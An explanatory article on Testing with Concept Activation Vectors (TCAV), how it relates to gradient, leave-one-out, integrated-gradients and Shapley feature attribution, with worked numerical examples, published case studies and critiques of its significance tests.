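# Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) and their relation to gradient-based feature attribution

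## What does feature attribution measure, and why ask about concepts?

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output for one input by giving each feature of that input (a pixel in a photograph, a word in a sentence, a column in a table) a number for its part in the output. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which gives such a number to a concept chosen by a person, such as "striped", that no single pixel carries. TCAV's calculation is based on the gradient, the simplest kind of feature attribution, and other researchers have since built concept scores on more elaborate kinds. The meaning of a concept score therefore depends on the kind of feature attribution behind it, and the different kinds measure quite different things.

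### A network in two halves

A classifier takes an input and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as zebra, cab and fire engine. A neural network computes these scores through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights, and the attribution methods below analyze the trained network without changing them.

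The numbers that a layer computes for one input form a vector called the activation, written a. The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities. Attribution methods usually explain the logit. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred the logit when searching for images that a network would rate highly for a class, because the probability of "zebra" can rise when the scores of other classes fall, even if the zebra logit stays the same.

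We can write a network as f(x) = h(g(x)), where g maps the input x to the activation a at some middle layer, and h maps a to the logit of the class under study. Pixel attribution is based on f as a function of x, while TCAV is based on h as a function of a.

### Five ways to score a feature

Feature attribution is simple for a linear model. If f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + c, the weight wᵢ is the rate at which the score changes with feature i, and wᵢxᵢ is feature i's contribution to the score. Deep networks are not linear, and each of the following methods extends this interpretation to them in a different way.

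Gradient saliency is the derivative of the logit with respect to each feature, taken at the input:

sᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Simonyan and colleagues justified this use of gradients with a first-order Taylor expansion. Near a given image, the network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. A small change affects the score most at the pixels with the largest derivatives, and one backward pass computes all of them. Their maps drop the sign of each derivative and, for colour images, keep the largest value across the colour channels, whereas TCAV depends on the sign. A derivative gives the effect of a very small change in a feature, which can differ greatly from what the feature already contributes to the score.

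Gradient times input is an estimate of that contribution:

xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The estimate is right if the slope at x stays the same all the way down to zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call it a reasonable starting point, then show how the gradient can fail using a one-variable network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so both gradient-based scores are zero, even though only x could have raised the output. This is usually called saturation.

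An obvious repair is to take the feature away and look at the output again. Leave-one-out does this:

LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to bᵢ)

Here b is the baseline, the value that represents an absent feature. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes an image version by Zeiler and Fergus, who covered parts of a picture with a grey patch and recorded the probability of the correct class for each patch position. In the saturated example, with baseline 0, leave-one-out gives f(2) − f(0) = 1, which is how much the output drops when only this feature is removed.

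Integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, keep the derivative but no longer rely on its value at a single point:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

Integrated gradients averages the derivative with respect to feature i as all features change together along a straight path from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the change in feature i. On the saturated function, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives an attribution of 1. A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

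IG scores always add up to f(x) − f(b). This is the sum property, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. By the chain rule, the rate at which f changes along the line is the sum over features of (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, and integrating that rate from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the total change. Each feature's IG score is therefore its contribution to the change in f as all the features move together from baseline to input.

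Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present and the rest sit at their baseline. Then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

with the sum running over every set S that leaves out i. The last bracket is what feature i adds to S. The factorials give the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when all n features arrive in random order. So φᵢ is the feature's average addition over all orders of arrival. Shapley proved that no other rule has four properties at once: the sum property, equal scores for interchangeable players, a zero for any player who never changes the payoff, and linearity when one adds or rescales games. The price is computation, since the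 exact formula needs v for all 2ⁿ sets. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider that generally infeasible beyond 20 features, so practitioners sample orders at random.

### Two features are enough for a disagreement

The table shows attribution scores for three functions at the input (1,1), with (0,0) as the baseline. Each function's output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, and each cell gives the scores for x₁ and x₂. Gradient times input has no column because both features equal 1, so it equals the gradient.

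| Function | Gradient | Leave-one-out | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| x₁x₂ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| x₁²x₂ | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (2/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/2) |

The function x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ is a smooth "or" because setting either feature to 1 brings the output to 1. When both features are 1, removing either one leaves the output unchanged. Leave-one-out therefore gives both a score of zero, and a user who saw only those scores would conclude that neither feature mattered, even though together they produced the whole output. The gradient is zero for a related reason. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂, which is 0 when x₂ is 1, so this is another case of saturation. Along the IG path both features equal t, so the derivative is 1 − t, which averages to 1/2 as t goes from 0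 to 1. For the Shapley value, x₁ contributes 1 if it is added before x₂ and 0 if it is added after, which also averages to 1/2.

With x₁x₂, an "and", the error is in the opposite direction. Removing either feature reduces the output from 1 to 0, so leave-one-out gives each feature a score of 1, as does the gradient, and the scores sum to 2. IG averages t along the path, and the Shapley value averages the 0 a feature adds when it arrives first with the 1 it adds when it arrives second, so both methods give each feature 1/2.

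The functions x₁²x₂ and x₁x₂ are equal whenever both features are 0 or 1. Leave-one-out and Shapley values use only those corner points, so they give both functions the same scores. The gradient and IG depend on slopes, which differ between the two functions. At the point (t, t) on the diagonal, the slopes of x₁²x₂ are 2t² for x₁ and t² for x₂, which average 2/3 and 1/3 as t goes from 0 to 1. The extra credit for x₁ reflects a real property of the model if the features are continuous, but it is an artefact if they are binary, because values between 0 and 1 then have no meaning. A concept such as "striped" could plausibly be treated as either binary or continuous.

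Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, explain such patterns by expanding the function around the baseline. Terms that involve only one feature are attributed to that feature. The other terms are interactions, in which several features are multiplied together, and the methods differ in how they divide them. Leave-one-out gives the whole interaction to every feature in it. Shapley values divide it equally. IG divides it in proportion to the exponents, so x₁ gets two thirds of x₁²x₂. In the "or", each feature has its own term worth 1, and the interaction is worth −1. Leave-one-out assigns the full −1 to each feature, so each ends up with 0, while IG and Shapley values assign −½ to each, so each ends up with ½.

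Deng and colleagues hold that the shares of an interaction should add up to the interaction, a requirement that IG and Shapley values meet and leave-one-out does not. This is a fair objection to leave-one-out if the aim is to divide credit. But if the aim is to predict what happens when a feature is removed, the leave-one-out score of 1 for each feature of an "and" is correct.

IG and Shapley values can also differ on functions without exponents. Sundararajan and colleagues take min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1,3), with baseline (0,0). IG follows the straight line from baseline to input, where x₁ is always the smaller of the two, so it gives x₁ the entire output of 1. Shapley values average over n! paths that switch on one feature at a time, and they give 1/2 to each feature because neither alone raises the minimum above zero. The choice of path changes how the total is split between the features,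 but not the total itself. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result here "seems somewhat subjective", and their case for IG is partly practical. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be switched on in too many orders to evaluate them all, and switching on pixels one by one produces mixtures of picture and baseline unlike anything in the training data. The straight line may have this second problem too, since a half-dimmed photograph may also be outside what the network has learned to handle.

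IG scores also depend on the baseline, even when the model and prediction stay the same. Sarpong and Commey compute IG for x₁x₂ at (1,1). From the baseline (0,0) the scores are (1/2, 1/2), and from (1,0) they are (0, 1), because only x₂ differs from the baseline. For images, the usual baseline is black. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, point out that a black pixel on a black car then automatically scores zero, however much the network relies on it, because xᵢ − bᵢ is zero. They would rather fill in removed pixels with plausible surroundings than use any fixed colour.

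These problems also occur outside toy functions. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions, and a heatmap means little to a reader who does not know which assumptions went into it.

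### Did the stripes matter?

Suppose a network labels a photograph "zebra" and someone wants to know whether the stripes mattered. A map of pixel scores can show, at least roughly, where the object is. Simonyan and colleagues used such maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network had been trained only on class labels, without any boxes. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still describes raw pixel maps as noisy and recommends Grad-CAM, a coarser method that scores regions using the feature maps of a late layer.

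Even a cleaner map scores only locations in the image. High scores on the zebra's flank are equally consistent with a network that responds to stripes, to black-and-white contrast, or to the outline of a horse. A stripe is a pattern across many pixels rather than a property of any single pixel.

Kim and colleagues make two further objections. A saliency map covers only one picture, so drawing a conclusion about zebras in general requires inspecting many maps by eye. Users also can't choose what is scored. Kim and colleagues give the example of two cat pictures, one with brighter ears on its saliency map, and ask what this shows about the importance of ears to the class "cat". Averaging the maps would not help much, because a pixel that falls on an ear in one photograph may fall on a sofa in the next. This objection is much weaker for a table of loan applications, where a column means the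 same thing in every row. Mucsányi and colleagues list a different type of question that people actually ask about a model: whether the "human" concept mattered, which concept mattered more, and whether that holds for all other predictions of the same class.

### A concept as a set of examples

To score "striped", one first has to define it in a form the network can process. Writing a formula over pixels would be impractical, so Kim and colleagues define a concept by examples. The user collects some pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures for contrast. In some of their experiments, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. The pictures need not come from the training data, and "striped" need not be one of the network's classes, so users can test the model for concepts its designers never considered.

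Kim and colleagues describe the step as a translation between two vector spaces, one with axes for the things a model computes with, such as pixels and neurons, and the other with axes for human ideas. Examples of a concept connect the two spaces. The lower half of the network, g, turns each example into an activation at the chosen layer, and a linear classifier separates these activations from those of the random pictures. The classifier gives a direction in activation space, called the concept activation vector (CAV). TCAV uses the slope of h along this direction, whereas saliency uses the slope of f along a pixel.

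Unlike a pixel, which is part of the input, a concept depends on the pictures someone chose to define it. If every striped example is a fabric on a white background, the set defines "striped fabric on white" just as well as it defines "striped". Mucsányi and colleagues add that collecting examples takes work, and that the approach needs a layer in which the network already separates the concept from other things, which a shallow network may lack.

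### From feature scores to concept scores

Once a concept has a representation inside the network, nothing obliges anyone to stay with the gradient. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, observe that one can treat concepts as the features and apply a feature-attribution method to them. They match four existing concept scores with four of the methods above:

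| Feature attribution | Concept score | What the concept score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | TCAV | the share of a class's inputs whose logit rises when the activation moves slightly in the concept's direction |
| Integrated gradients | TCAV-ICS | the gradient in the concept's direction, accumulated from a baseline activation without the concept up to the actual activation |
| Leave-one-out | CaCE (causal concept effect) | the average difference in output between setting the concept to present and setting it to absent |
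| Shapley values | ConceptSHAP | the concept's average addition to the completeness score, which is how much of the model's accuracy a set of concepts can recover |

If the match is good, the methods should disagree about concepts in the same way they disagree about the inputs of the toy functions. Suppose either stripes or a horse-like shape is enough to activate a zebra detector. On pictures with both, the detector behaves like x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. The slope in the direction of "striped" is close to zero, removing the stripes changes little, and only IG-type or Shapley-type methods give the stripes any credit.

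Yeh and colleagues claim only that the paired scores are related, and the scores correspond less closely than a table suggests. Saliency gives a slope for one input, while a TCAV score counts the signs of slopes across many inputs. ConceptSHAP divides up accuracy over a whole dataset, whereas the Shapley values above divide up one output. The larger difference is that pixels are separate coordinates, so one can set a pixel to its baseline without changing its neighbours. The directions for two related concepts can overlap, so removing one concept may remove part of the other. Yeh and colleagues left open whether other approaches to feature importance could be usefully extended to concepts.

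## How does TCAV turn a gradient into a concept score?

In TCAV, an analyst first computes the CAV, then measures the slope of the class logit along it for every image of a class. This requires only example images and access to the gradient at one hidden layer.

### Finding a direction for "striped"

Captum's *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for an open-source interpretability library, uses 120 pictures each of striped, zigzagged and dotted textures as concept examples, and several random sets of 120 ImageNet pictures for contrast. The random pictures must differ from the concept pictures and from the zebra photographs the analyst will test later. The same method works for text. PAIR's *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV*, a tutorial from a Google research group, tests whether mentions of music affect a sentiment classifier and finds no specific effect. Choosing the sentences is the hard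 part with text, because features of language overlap in ways people don't always notice.

Next the analyst picks a layer and runs every picture through the network up to that layer, recording the activation a = g(x). In an image network, a layer usually has many channels, each with a value at every position on a grid. Kim and colleagues flatten these values into one vector. The concept direction therefore has separate entries for each position, and *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that a CAV can depend on where in the picture the concept appears.

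A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. It gives each activation the score

w · a + c

which should be positive for concept examples and negative for random ones. The boundary between the two sides is the flat surface where the score is zero. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the concept examples and scaled to length 1:

v = w / ‖w‖

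A step along v raises the classifier's score more than an equally long step in any other direction, and a step parallel to the boundary leaves the score unchanged. So v is the direction in which an activation becomes "more striped" most quickly, as measured by this classifier. Fixing the length of v at 1 makes slopes along different CAVs comparable, since doubling v would double every slope.

TCAV can use different linear classifiers. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports that the original code defaults to a linear support vector machine and that the official repository also offers logistic regression. Some later methods skip the classifier and subtract the average random activation from the average concept activation, which Wenkmann and Garreau cite as about 46 times faster. The resulting vector may point in a different direction from the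 one a classifier gives. If some neurons vary a lot for reasons unrelated to stripes, a classifier can learn to give them less weight, but subtracting averages does not correct for that variation.

Kim and colleagues checked their CAVs by eye. They sorted images that hadn't been used to train a CAV by the cosine of the angle between each image's activation and the CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" concept, the top three were pinstripes, and when they sorted neckties by a "model women" concept, the top three showed women wearing neckties. They also generated images that push the activation as far as possible along a CAV, and got recognisable patterns for knitted texture, corgis and huskies. The pinstripes show that the "CEO" vector is related to CEOs but also includes their clothes, so a score computed with it would include them too.

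### The slope along the direction

Conceptual sensitivity is the rate at which the class logit changes when the activation moves along the CAV:

S(x) = lim [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v, as ε goes to 0

Here ∇h(a) is the gradient of the logit with respect to the activation, with one entry per neuron. The second equality holds because, for a small step, each neuron changes by ε times its entry in v, and the logit changes by the sum of each neuron's change times its entry in the gradient. One backward pass from the logit to the chosen layer gives the whole gradient, which the analyst can reuse for any number of concepts, with one dot product for each.

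The link to gradient saliency is exact. Let eᵢ be the vector with a 1 at pixel i and 0 everywhere else. Then

saliency of pixel i = ∂f/∂xᵢ = ∇f(x) · eᵢ

conceptual sensitivity = ∇h(a) · v

Saliency and TCAV both compute directional derivatives. Saliency measures how the network's output changes as the input moves along one pixel's axis. TCAV measures how the output changes as the activation at a chosen layer moves along a learned direction v, which usually involves many neurons. This derivative depends only on the layers after the chosen one, while saliency's depends on the whole network. If the chosen layer were the input and v were a single pixel's axis, S(x) would be that pixel's signed saliency.

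One can also write S(x) as a derivative with respect to a single number that measures the concept. Let u = v · a, the extent of the activation in the concept's direction. Any activation splits into uv and a remainder r that is perpendicular to v. If r stays fixed and u varies, then

∂h(uv + r)/∂u = ∇h(a) · v = S(x)

So u is a concept coordinate, and it plays the role that a pixel value plays in saliency. Up to a constant, u is the activation's distance from the classifier's boundary. S(x) is the rate at which the zebra logit rises as the activation moves further into the striped side, with everything perpendicular to v held fixed.

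Adding slightly more stripes to a real photograph would probably also move its activation in directions other than v, and there may be no photograph whose activation is exactly a + εv. The derivative is still well defined, but it measures the effect of changing the activation directly rather than editing a picture.

### Four images, worked through

Suppose the layer has only two neurons and the CAV is v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The class has four images, with these gradients:

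| Image | Gradient of the logit | Dot product with v | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 | 0.6 | yes |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.25) | 0.3 − 0.2 | 0.1 | yes |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 | −0.2 | no |
| 4 | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 | 2.0 | yes |

The TCAV score for a class is the share of its images with positive sensitivity:

TCAV = (number of images in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of images in the class)

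Three of the four are positive, so the score is 3/4. The mean sensitivity is 2.5/4 = 0.625.

The CAV is the same in every row, so the sensitivities differ only because the gradient does. The gradient can differ between images only if h is nonlinear. In many classifiers, the logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so the gradient at that layer is the same vector for every image. Every image then has the same sensitivity, and the TCAV score for a single CAV can only be 0 or 1. A published score of, say, 0.8 at such a layer must come from averaging over several CAVs and does not measure variation among the zebras.

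### What the sign count keeps and loses

Counting signs makes the score easy to compare. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) explains that TCAV uses the sign because the derivatives have no natural scale, so nobody knows in advance whether 0.6 is large for a given layer and class. If every logit were twice as large, the mean sensitivity would double from 0.625 to 1.25, but the TCAV score would stay at 3/4. Counting signs also limits the influence of any one image. If the fourth gradient were (20, 10), the original mean would jump to 5.125, but the TCAV score would still be 3/4.

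In the TCAV score, a sensitivity of 0.1 counts as much as one of 2.0. A class in which every image has a sensitivity of 0.001 gets the maximum score of 1, while a class in which only nine images out of ten have a positive sensitivity gets 0.9, even if each of those sensitivities is 5. The score measures how consistently moving in a concept's direction raises the logit, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a larger effect.

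A small change in a sensitivity near zero can also have a large effect on the TCAV score. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) trace this weakness to the jump in the sign function. Suppose the second image's gradient were (0.5, −0.4) instead of (0.5, −0.25). Its sensitivity would be 0.3 − 0.32 = −0.02, and the TCAV score would fall from 3/4 to 1/2, while the mean sensitivity would fall only from 0.625 to 0.595.

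According to Wenkmann and Garreau, a TCAV score close to 1 means the concept pushes the model towards the class, a low score means it pushes the model strongly away from the class, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

Scores of 0 and 0.5 are ambiguous. A slope of exactly zero counts as "not positive", so a concept with no local effect on any image gets a score of 0, the same as a concept that lowers the logit on every image. This happens with the zebra detector that fires for either stripes or a horse-like shape when the pictures have both. A score of 0.5 may come from slopes of 2 on half the images and −2 on the other half, in which case the concept affects the logit strongly but in opposite directions.

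Kim and colleagues note that a measure could also take magnitude into account. *CEBaB* (2022), a study of how concepts affect language models, does this by passing the raw directional derivative through a tanh function, because it compares the result with differences in probability. Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability* documentation describes both a sign count and a magnitude-based score. A simple magnitude-based score divides the sum of the positive sensitivities by the sum of all absolute sensitivities. In the worked example this gives 2.7/2.9, or about 0.93, well above the sign-count score of 3/4 because the one negative slope is small.

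None of these versions has the sum property. TCAV scores of 0.9 for "striped" and 0.8 for "four-legged" are separate fractions of the same set of photographs, so they don't divide the zebra logit between the two concepts.

### Comparing one concept with another

Related concepts often have similar CAVs. Kim and colleagues give the example of brown hair and black hair, whose CAVs both largely represent hair in general, so their separate scores may hardly differ. A relative CAV replaces the random pictures with examples of the other concept. The classifier then separates brown hair from black hair, and the vector perpendicular to its decision boundary captures what distinguishes them. With more than two concepts, the contrast set combines all the others, such as dotted and meshed textures when the concept is striped.

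When the vector separates two concepts, swapping their roles flips the sign of the vector and of every sensitivity. If (0.6, 0.8) were the vector for stripes against dots, the vector for dots against stripes would be (−0.6, −0.8), and its TCAV score would be 1/4. The two scores add up to 1 unless some sensitivities are exactly zero. A high score for stripes therefore guarantees a low score for dots, regardless of how the network uses either concept.

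The arithmetic is easiest to see when the CAV is a difference of average activations, m₁ for stripes and m₂ for dots. The sensitivity then has the same sign as

∇h(a) · m₁ − ∇h(a) · m₂

If the first term is −1 and the second is −3, the difference is +2, so the image counts in favour of stripes even though both terms are negative. Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend relative CAVs for finding which of several concepts is most relevant, but not for deciding whether a concept is relevant at all.

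### Zebras, dumbbells and aprons

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to every layer of GoogleNet and the last three layers of Inception V3, two widely used image classifiers. They tested colours, textures, objects, gender and race, none of which were among the networks' class labels. Many of the scores were relative.

Some results matched common sense, such as the importance of red for fire engines, the Siberian husky for dogsleds, and stripes for zebras. "Dotted" also had a high score for zebras at one GoogleNet layer, but the CAVs behind it failed a significance test, and "striped" ranked first among the textures for every CAV that passed. Such results are reassuring but weak evidence that the method works, since people could have guessed them without looking inside the network.

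The dumbbell result is more informative. With only 30 pictures per concept, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more to the dumbbell class than the other concepts they tried. Earlier work at Google had generated images to increase the network's dumbbell response, and these images showed an arm holding the dumbbell. The two methods probe the network in different ways, so their agreement makes it more likely that the network had learned arms as part of a dumbbell.

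TCAV also gave a high score to "female" for the class "apron". It linked ping-pong balls to a particular race, an association that Stock and Cisse had already described without quantifying it. Neither network had gender or race as a training label. These scores are a good reason to investigate a model for bias, but they don't establish what the model responds to. Pictures of women can differ from the contrast pictures in hair, clothing and setting as well as gender, and the classifier may use any of these differences.

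Scores also varied by layer. For the ping-pong class, the race concept had a stronger signal near the output, while texture influenced the zebra score in earlier layers. Kim and colleagues interpret scores near the output as reflecting a more direct influence on the prediction.

In an appendix, Kim and colleagues altered images to make a network misclassify them as zebras. One was essentially random noise, which the network classified as a zebra with 100% confidence. Another was an ordinary non-zebra photograph with imperceptible changes, which it classified as a zebra with 99% confidence. The TCAV scores for these images were distributed differently from those for real zebras. The researchers suggest that unusual concept scores could be used to flag possible attacks of this kind, but they tried only one simple attack and don't claim to have a defence.

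### Grading eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is a treatable complication of diabetes that can lead to blindness. Doctors grade it from photographs of the retina on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe), using signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels). These signs are well suited to testing as concepts, and the TCAV scores can be compared with written grading criteria.

For level 4, Kim and colleagues found high TCAV scores for the relevant signs and a low score for a sign with no diagnostic value. For level 1, microaneurysms scored highly, as they should, but so did HMA, another kind of aneurysm that is typical of level 2. The model also often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1.

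A high TCAV score for HMA at level 1 means that the level 1 logit rises in the HMA direction, which on its own would make the model choose level 1 more often. Explaining why the model grades level 1 eyes as level 2 also requires the slope of the level 2 logit in that direction on the same images, because the grade depends on which logit rises more. The score does suggest that the model fails to separate the two levels as doctors do.

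Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, repeated the exercise with a different network, whose accuracy was 81.2%. For each of six signs, they used 45 images with the sign and 45 without, and balanced the other signs between the two sets so that the CAV would not reflect them. They scored 50 test images from each level. Microaneurysms scored highest at level 1, where they should be the only abnormality, and new blood vessels scored highest at level 4, the only level at which they occur.

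Level 2 was the exception, because its highest-scoring concept was IRMA, a small-vessel abnormality that doctors associate mainly with level 3. Storås and Sundgaard found that several level 2 images did contain IRMA, so the network may have learned the association from its training set. They also masked the concept images to show only the area around each sign. This made no significant difference, although the mask removed very little from low-resolution images.

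Both studies compare the scores with medical criteria, but neither could assume that the scores are accurate or that the network grades as doctors do. Agreement with the criteria supports one of these conclusions only if the other is already known to be true. Kim and colleagues ran a separate experiment, with captions printed on photographs, to obtain an approximate ground truth.

### Encoded, sensitive or responsible?

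"Does the network use stripes?" can mean at least three things, and TCAV's calculations answer only two of them.

A layer encodes a concept if its activations contain information about it. This can be measured by the accuracy of the classifier behind the CAV on pictures it hasn't seen. Kim and colleagues held out a test set one third the size of the training set. Accuracy for colours was high throughout the network, while accuracy for more abstract concepts, such as objects, rose in the higher layers. They treat these accuracies as lower bounds because a layer may contain information that a linear classifier can't extract.

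Another meaning is that the output is sensitive to the concept, and S(x) measures this sensitivity. Schnoor and colleagues distinguish it from encoding. A layer may fully represent colour even if the upper half of the network doesn't use it. Ideally, the gradient would then be perpendicular to the colour CAV and the sensitivity would be zero.

The TCAV score counts how many sensitivities are positive and ignores their size, so a concept that barely affects the output can still score high. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, but colour had no relation to the label, and the network reached 100% test accuracy on orientation. Its layers still encoded colour well enough to give significant CAVs. The sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, yet colour passed TCAV's significance test in two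 of the three layers. A slight tilt of the CAV towards the gradient may be enough to cause this. If the gradient is (1, 0) on every image and the CAV is about (0.01, 1), almost perpendicular to it, every sensitivity is 0.01 and the TCAV score is 1.

Schrouff and colleagues point out that a high directional derivative doesn't quantify a concept's contribution to a particular prediction. Moving in the concept's direction might raise the prediction from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9, and the slope at one point isn't enough to tell which. If the network is saturated, the slope can be zero even for a concept that produced the output.

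Sensitivity to a concept can differ from the concept's contribution to the logit even without saturation. Suppose the zebra logit is 2u plus terms that don't involve stripes, where u is the stripe coordinate and u = 0 means no stripes. In a photograph with u = 3, the stripes contribute 6 to the logit. In a photograph of a zebra so badly lit that no stripes are visible, u = 0 and they contribute nothing. The sensitivity is 2 in both cases, so both photographs add equally to the TCAV score.

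## How much does a TCAV score depend on chance?

Two analysts who test the same network with the same striped pictures can get different TCAV scores, because each uses different random pictures for contrast. Wenkmann and Garreau describe a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. The concept seems to have a positive effect on the class in the first run and no consistent effect in the second.

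### A CAV from random pictures

A linear classifier returns a boundary for any two sets of pictures, even if the sets don't differ meaningfully. An analyst could label 50 random pictures "concept" and 50 others "contrast" and still get a CAV. The classifier would probably separate the two sets perfectly, because a layer often has thousands of neurons. When there are fewer points than dimensions, a flat surface can almost always separate them, no matter how they are labeled. But the classifier would do no better than guessing on new pictures.

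Subtracting average activations has the same problem. The averages of two random sets always differ a little, and scaling the difference to length 1 makes an accidental direction look just like a real one. The logit has a slope along this direction too, so the meaningless CAV also gets a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues proposed a significance test to guard against this.

### Three significance tests

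In Kim and colleagues' test, the analyst trains the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random pictures each time. A meaningful concept should give similar scores across runs. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect if the concept is unrelated to the class:

t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √number of runs)

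They also halve the significance threshold because they test two hypotheses (a Bonferroni correction). With 500 runs, even a small difference from 0.5 can be statistically significant. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 gives t ≈ 4.5, well above the usual cut-off of about 2.

The released TCAV code compares the concept's scores with the scores of random CAVs, which come from random pictures alone, instead of with a fixed 0.5. Schrouff and colleagues noticed this mismatch and confirmed it with the method's developers.

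Schrouff and colleagues add a permutation test that checks the CAV itself before anyone looks at its score. They resample the training pictures 100 times, and each time train one CAV with the true labels and ten with the "concept" and "contrast" labels shuffled. The CAV passes if fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions classify unseen pictures as well as the one trained with true labels. The threshold must be stricter when several concepts are tested.

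Passing the permutation test means only that the layer encodes the concept, and a CAV can pass without a very accurate classifier. In an ImageNet network, Schrouff and colleagues' CAV for perceived race passed with a classifier accuracy of 75%, compared with about 99% for basketball concepts such as the hoop. Comparing the CAV's sensitivities with the distribution from the shuffled CAVs comes closer to testing whether the network uses the concept.

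### Why 0.5 can be a poor null value

Random CAVs score 0.5 on average. Swapping the two random sets reverses the vector, so a positive slope is as likely as a negative one on any image. But a single random CAV can score very far from 0.5.

The extreme case is the one described earlier, a layer where the logit is a weighted sum of the activations:

h(a) = k · a + c

Every image then has the same sensitivity, k · v, so a CAV scores 1 if k · v is positive and 0 otherwise. A random CAV is therefore equally likely to score 0 or 1.

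Earlier layers have a milder version of this problem. Suppose v is equally likely to point in any direction, and the gradients of any two images are 60 degrees apart. The two images' sensitivities to v then have the same sign two thirds of the time. Over a large class, the score of a random CAV has a standard deviation of about 0.29, so chance alone often produces scores as low as 0.2 or as high as 0.8.

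In practice, Schrouff and colleagues found that scores for concepts irrelevant to a network's task were typically close to 0 or 1 and flipped from one resample of the CAV's training pictures to the next.

Averaging over 500 runs doesn't solve the problem, because every run uses the same concept pictures. This is easiest to see at a linear layer when v is the difference between the average activations, m₁ for the concept pictures and m₂ for the random ones. The sign of k · v is then the sign of

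(k · m₁ + c) − (k · m₂ + c)

The two brackets are the average zebra logits of the concept pictures and the random pictures. At this layer, the TCAV score depends only on which set has the higher average, and the zebra photographs do not affect it.

The "concept" can itself be a random set of the same size as the contrast sets. If its average logit happens to be higher than that of 75% of other random sets, it gets a score of 1 in about 75% of the runs, and with 500 runs t is about 13. A random set is equally likely to have any rank, so its average score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Only averages between about 0.45 and 0.55 fail the test, so roughly nine in ten meaningless concepts pass.

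Comparing the scores with those of random CAVs is not enough to fix this. If each random CAV comes from a fresh pair of random sets, the random CAVs' scores also average 0.5, and a t-test between the two averages has much the same weakness. A better method would be to treat many random sets as concepts, put each one through the full series of runs, and see where the real concept's average falls among theirs. At a linear layer, an average of 0.9 would not be unusual, because one random set in five would be at least as far from 0.5.

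### More pictures steady the direction

Wenkmann and Garreau studied how much the choice of random examples matters. They kept the concept examples fixed and varied the number of random examples, N, from 10 to 300. For each N, they computed 50 CAVs from different random draws, then repeated the procedure ten times. They did this for image classifiers, a model that predicts income from census data, language models that process film reviews, and models that combine images and text.

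They measure a CAV's variability by adding up the variances of its entries. Their main theorem is that the variance of a CAV from logistic regression falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures, if the CAV approaches a limiting direction as N grows and some technical conditions hold. Ten times as many random pictures give a tenth of the variance, or about a third of the standard deviation. For a given image, the sensitivity is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries, so its variance falls at the same rate.

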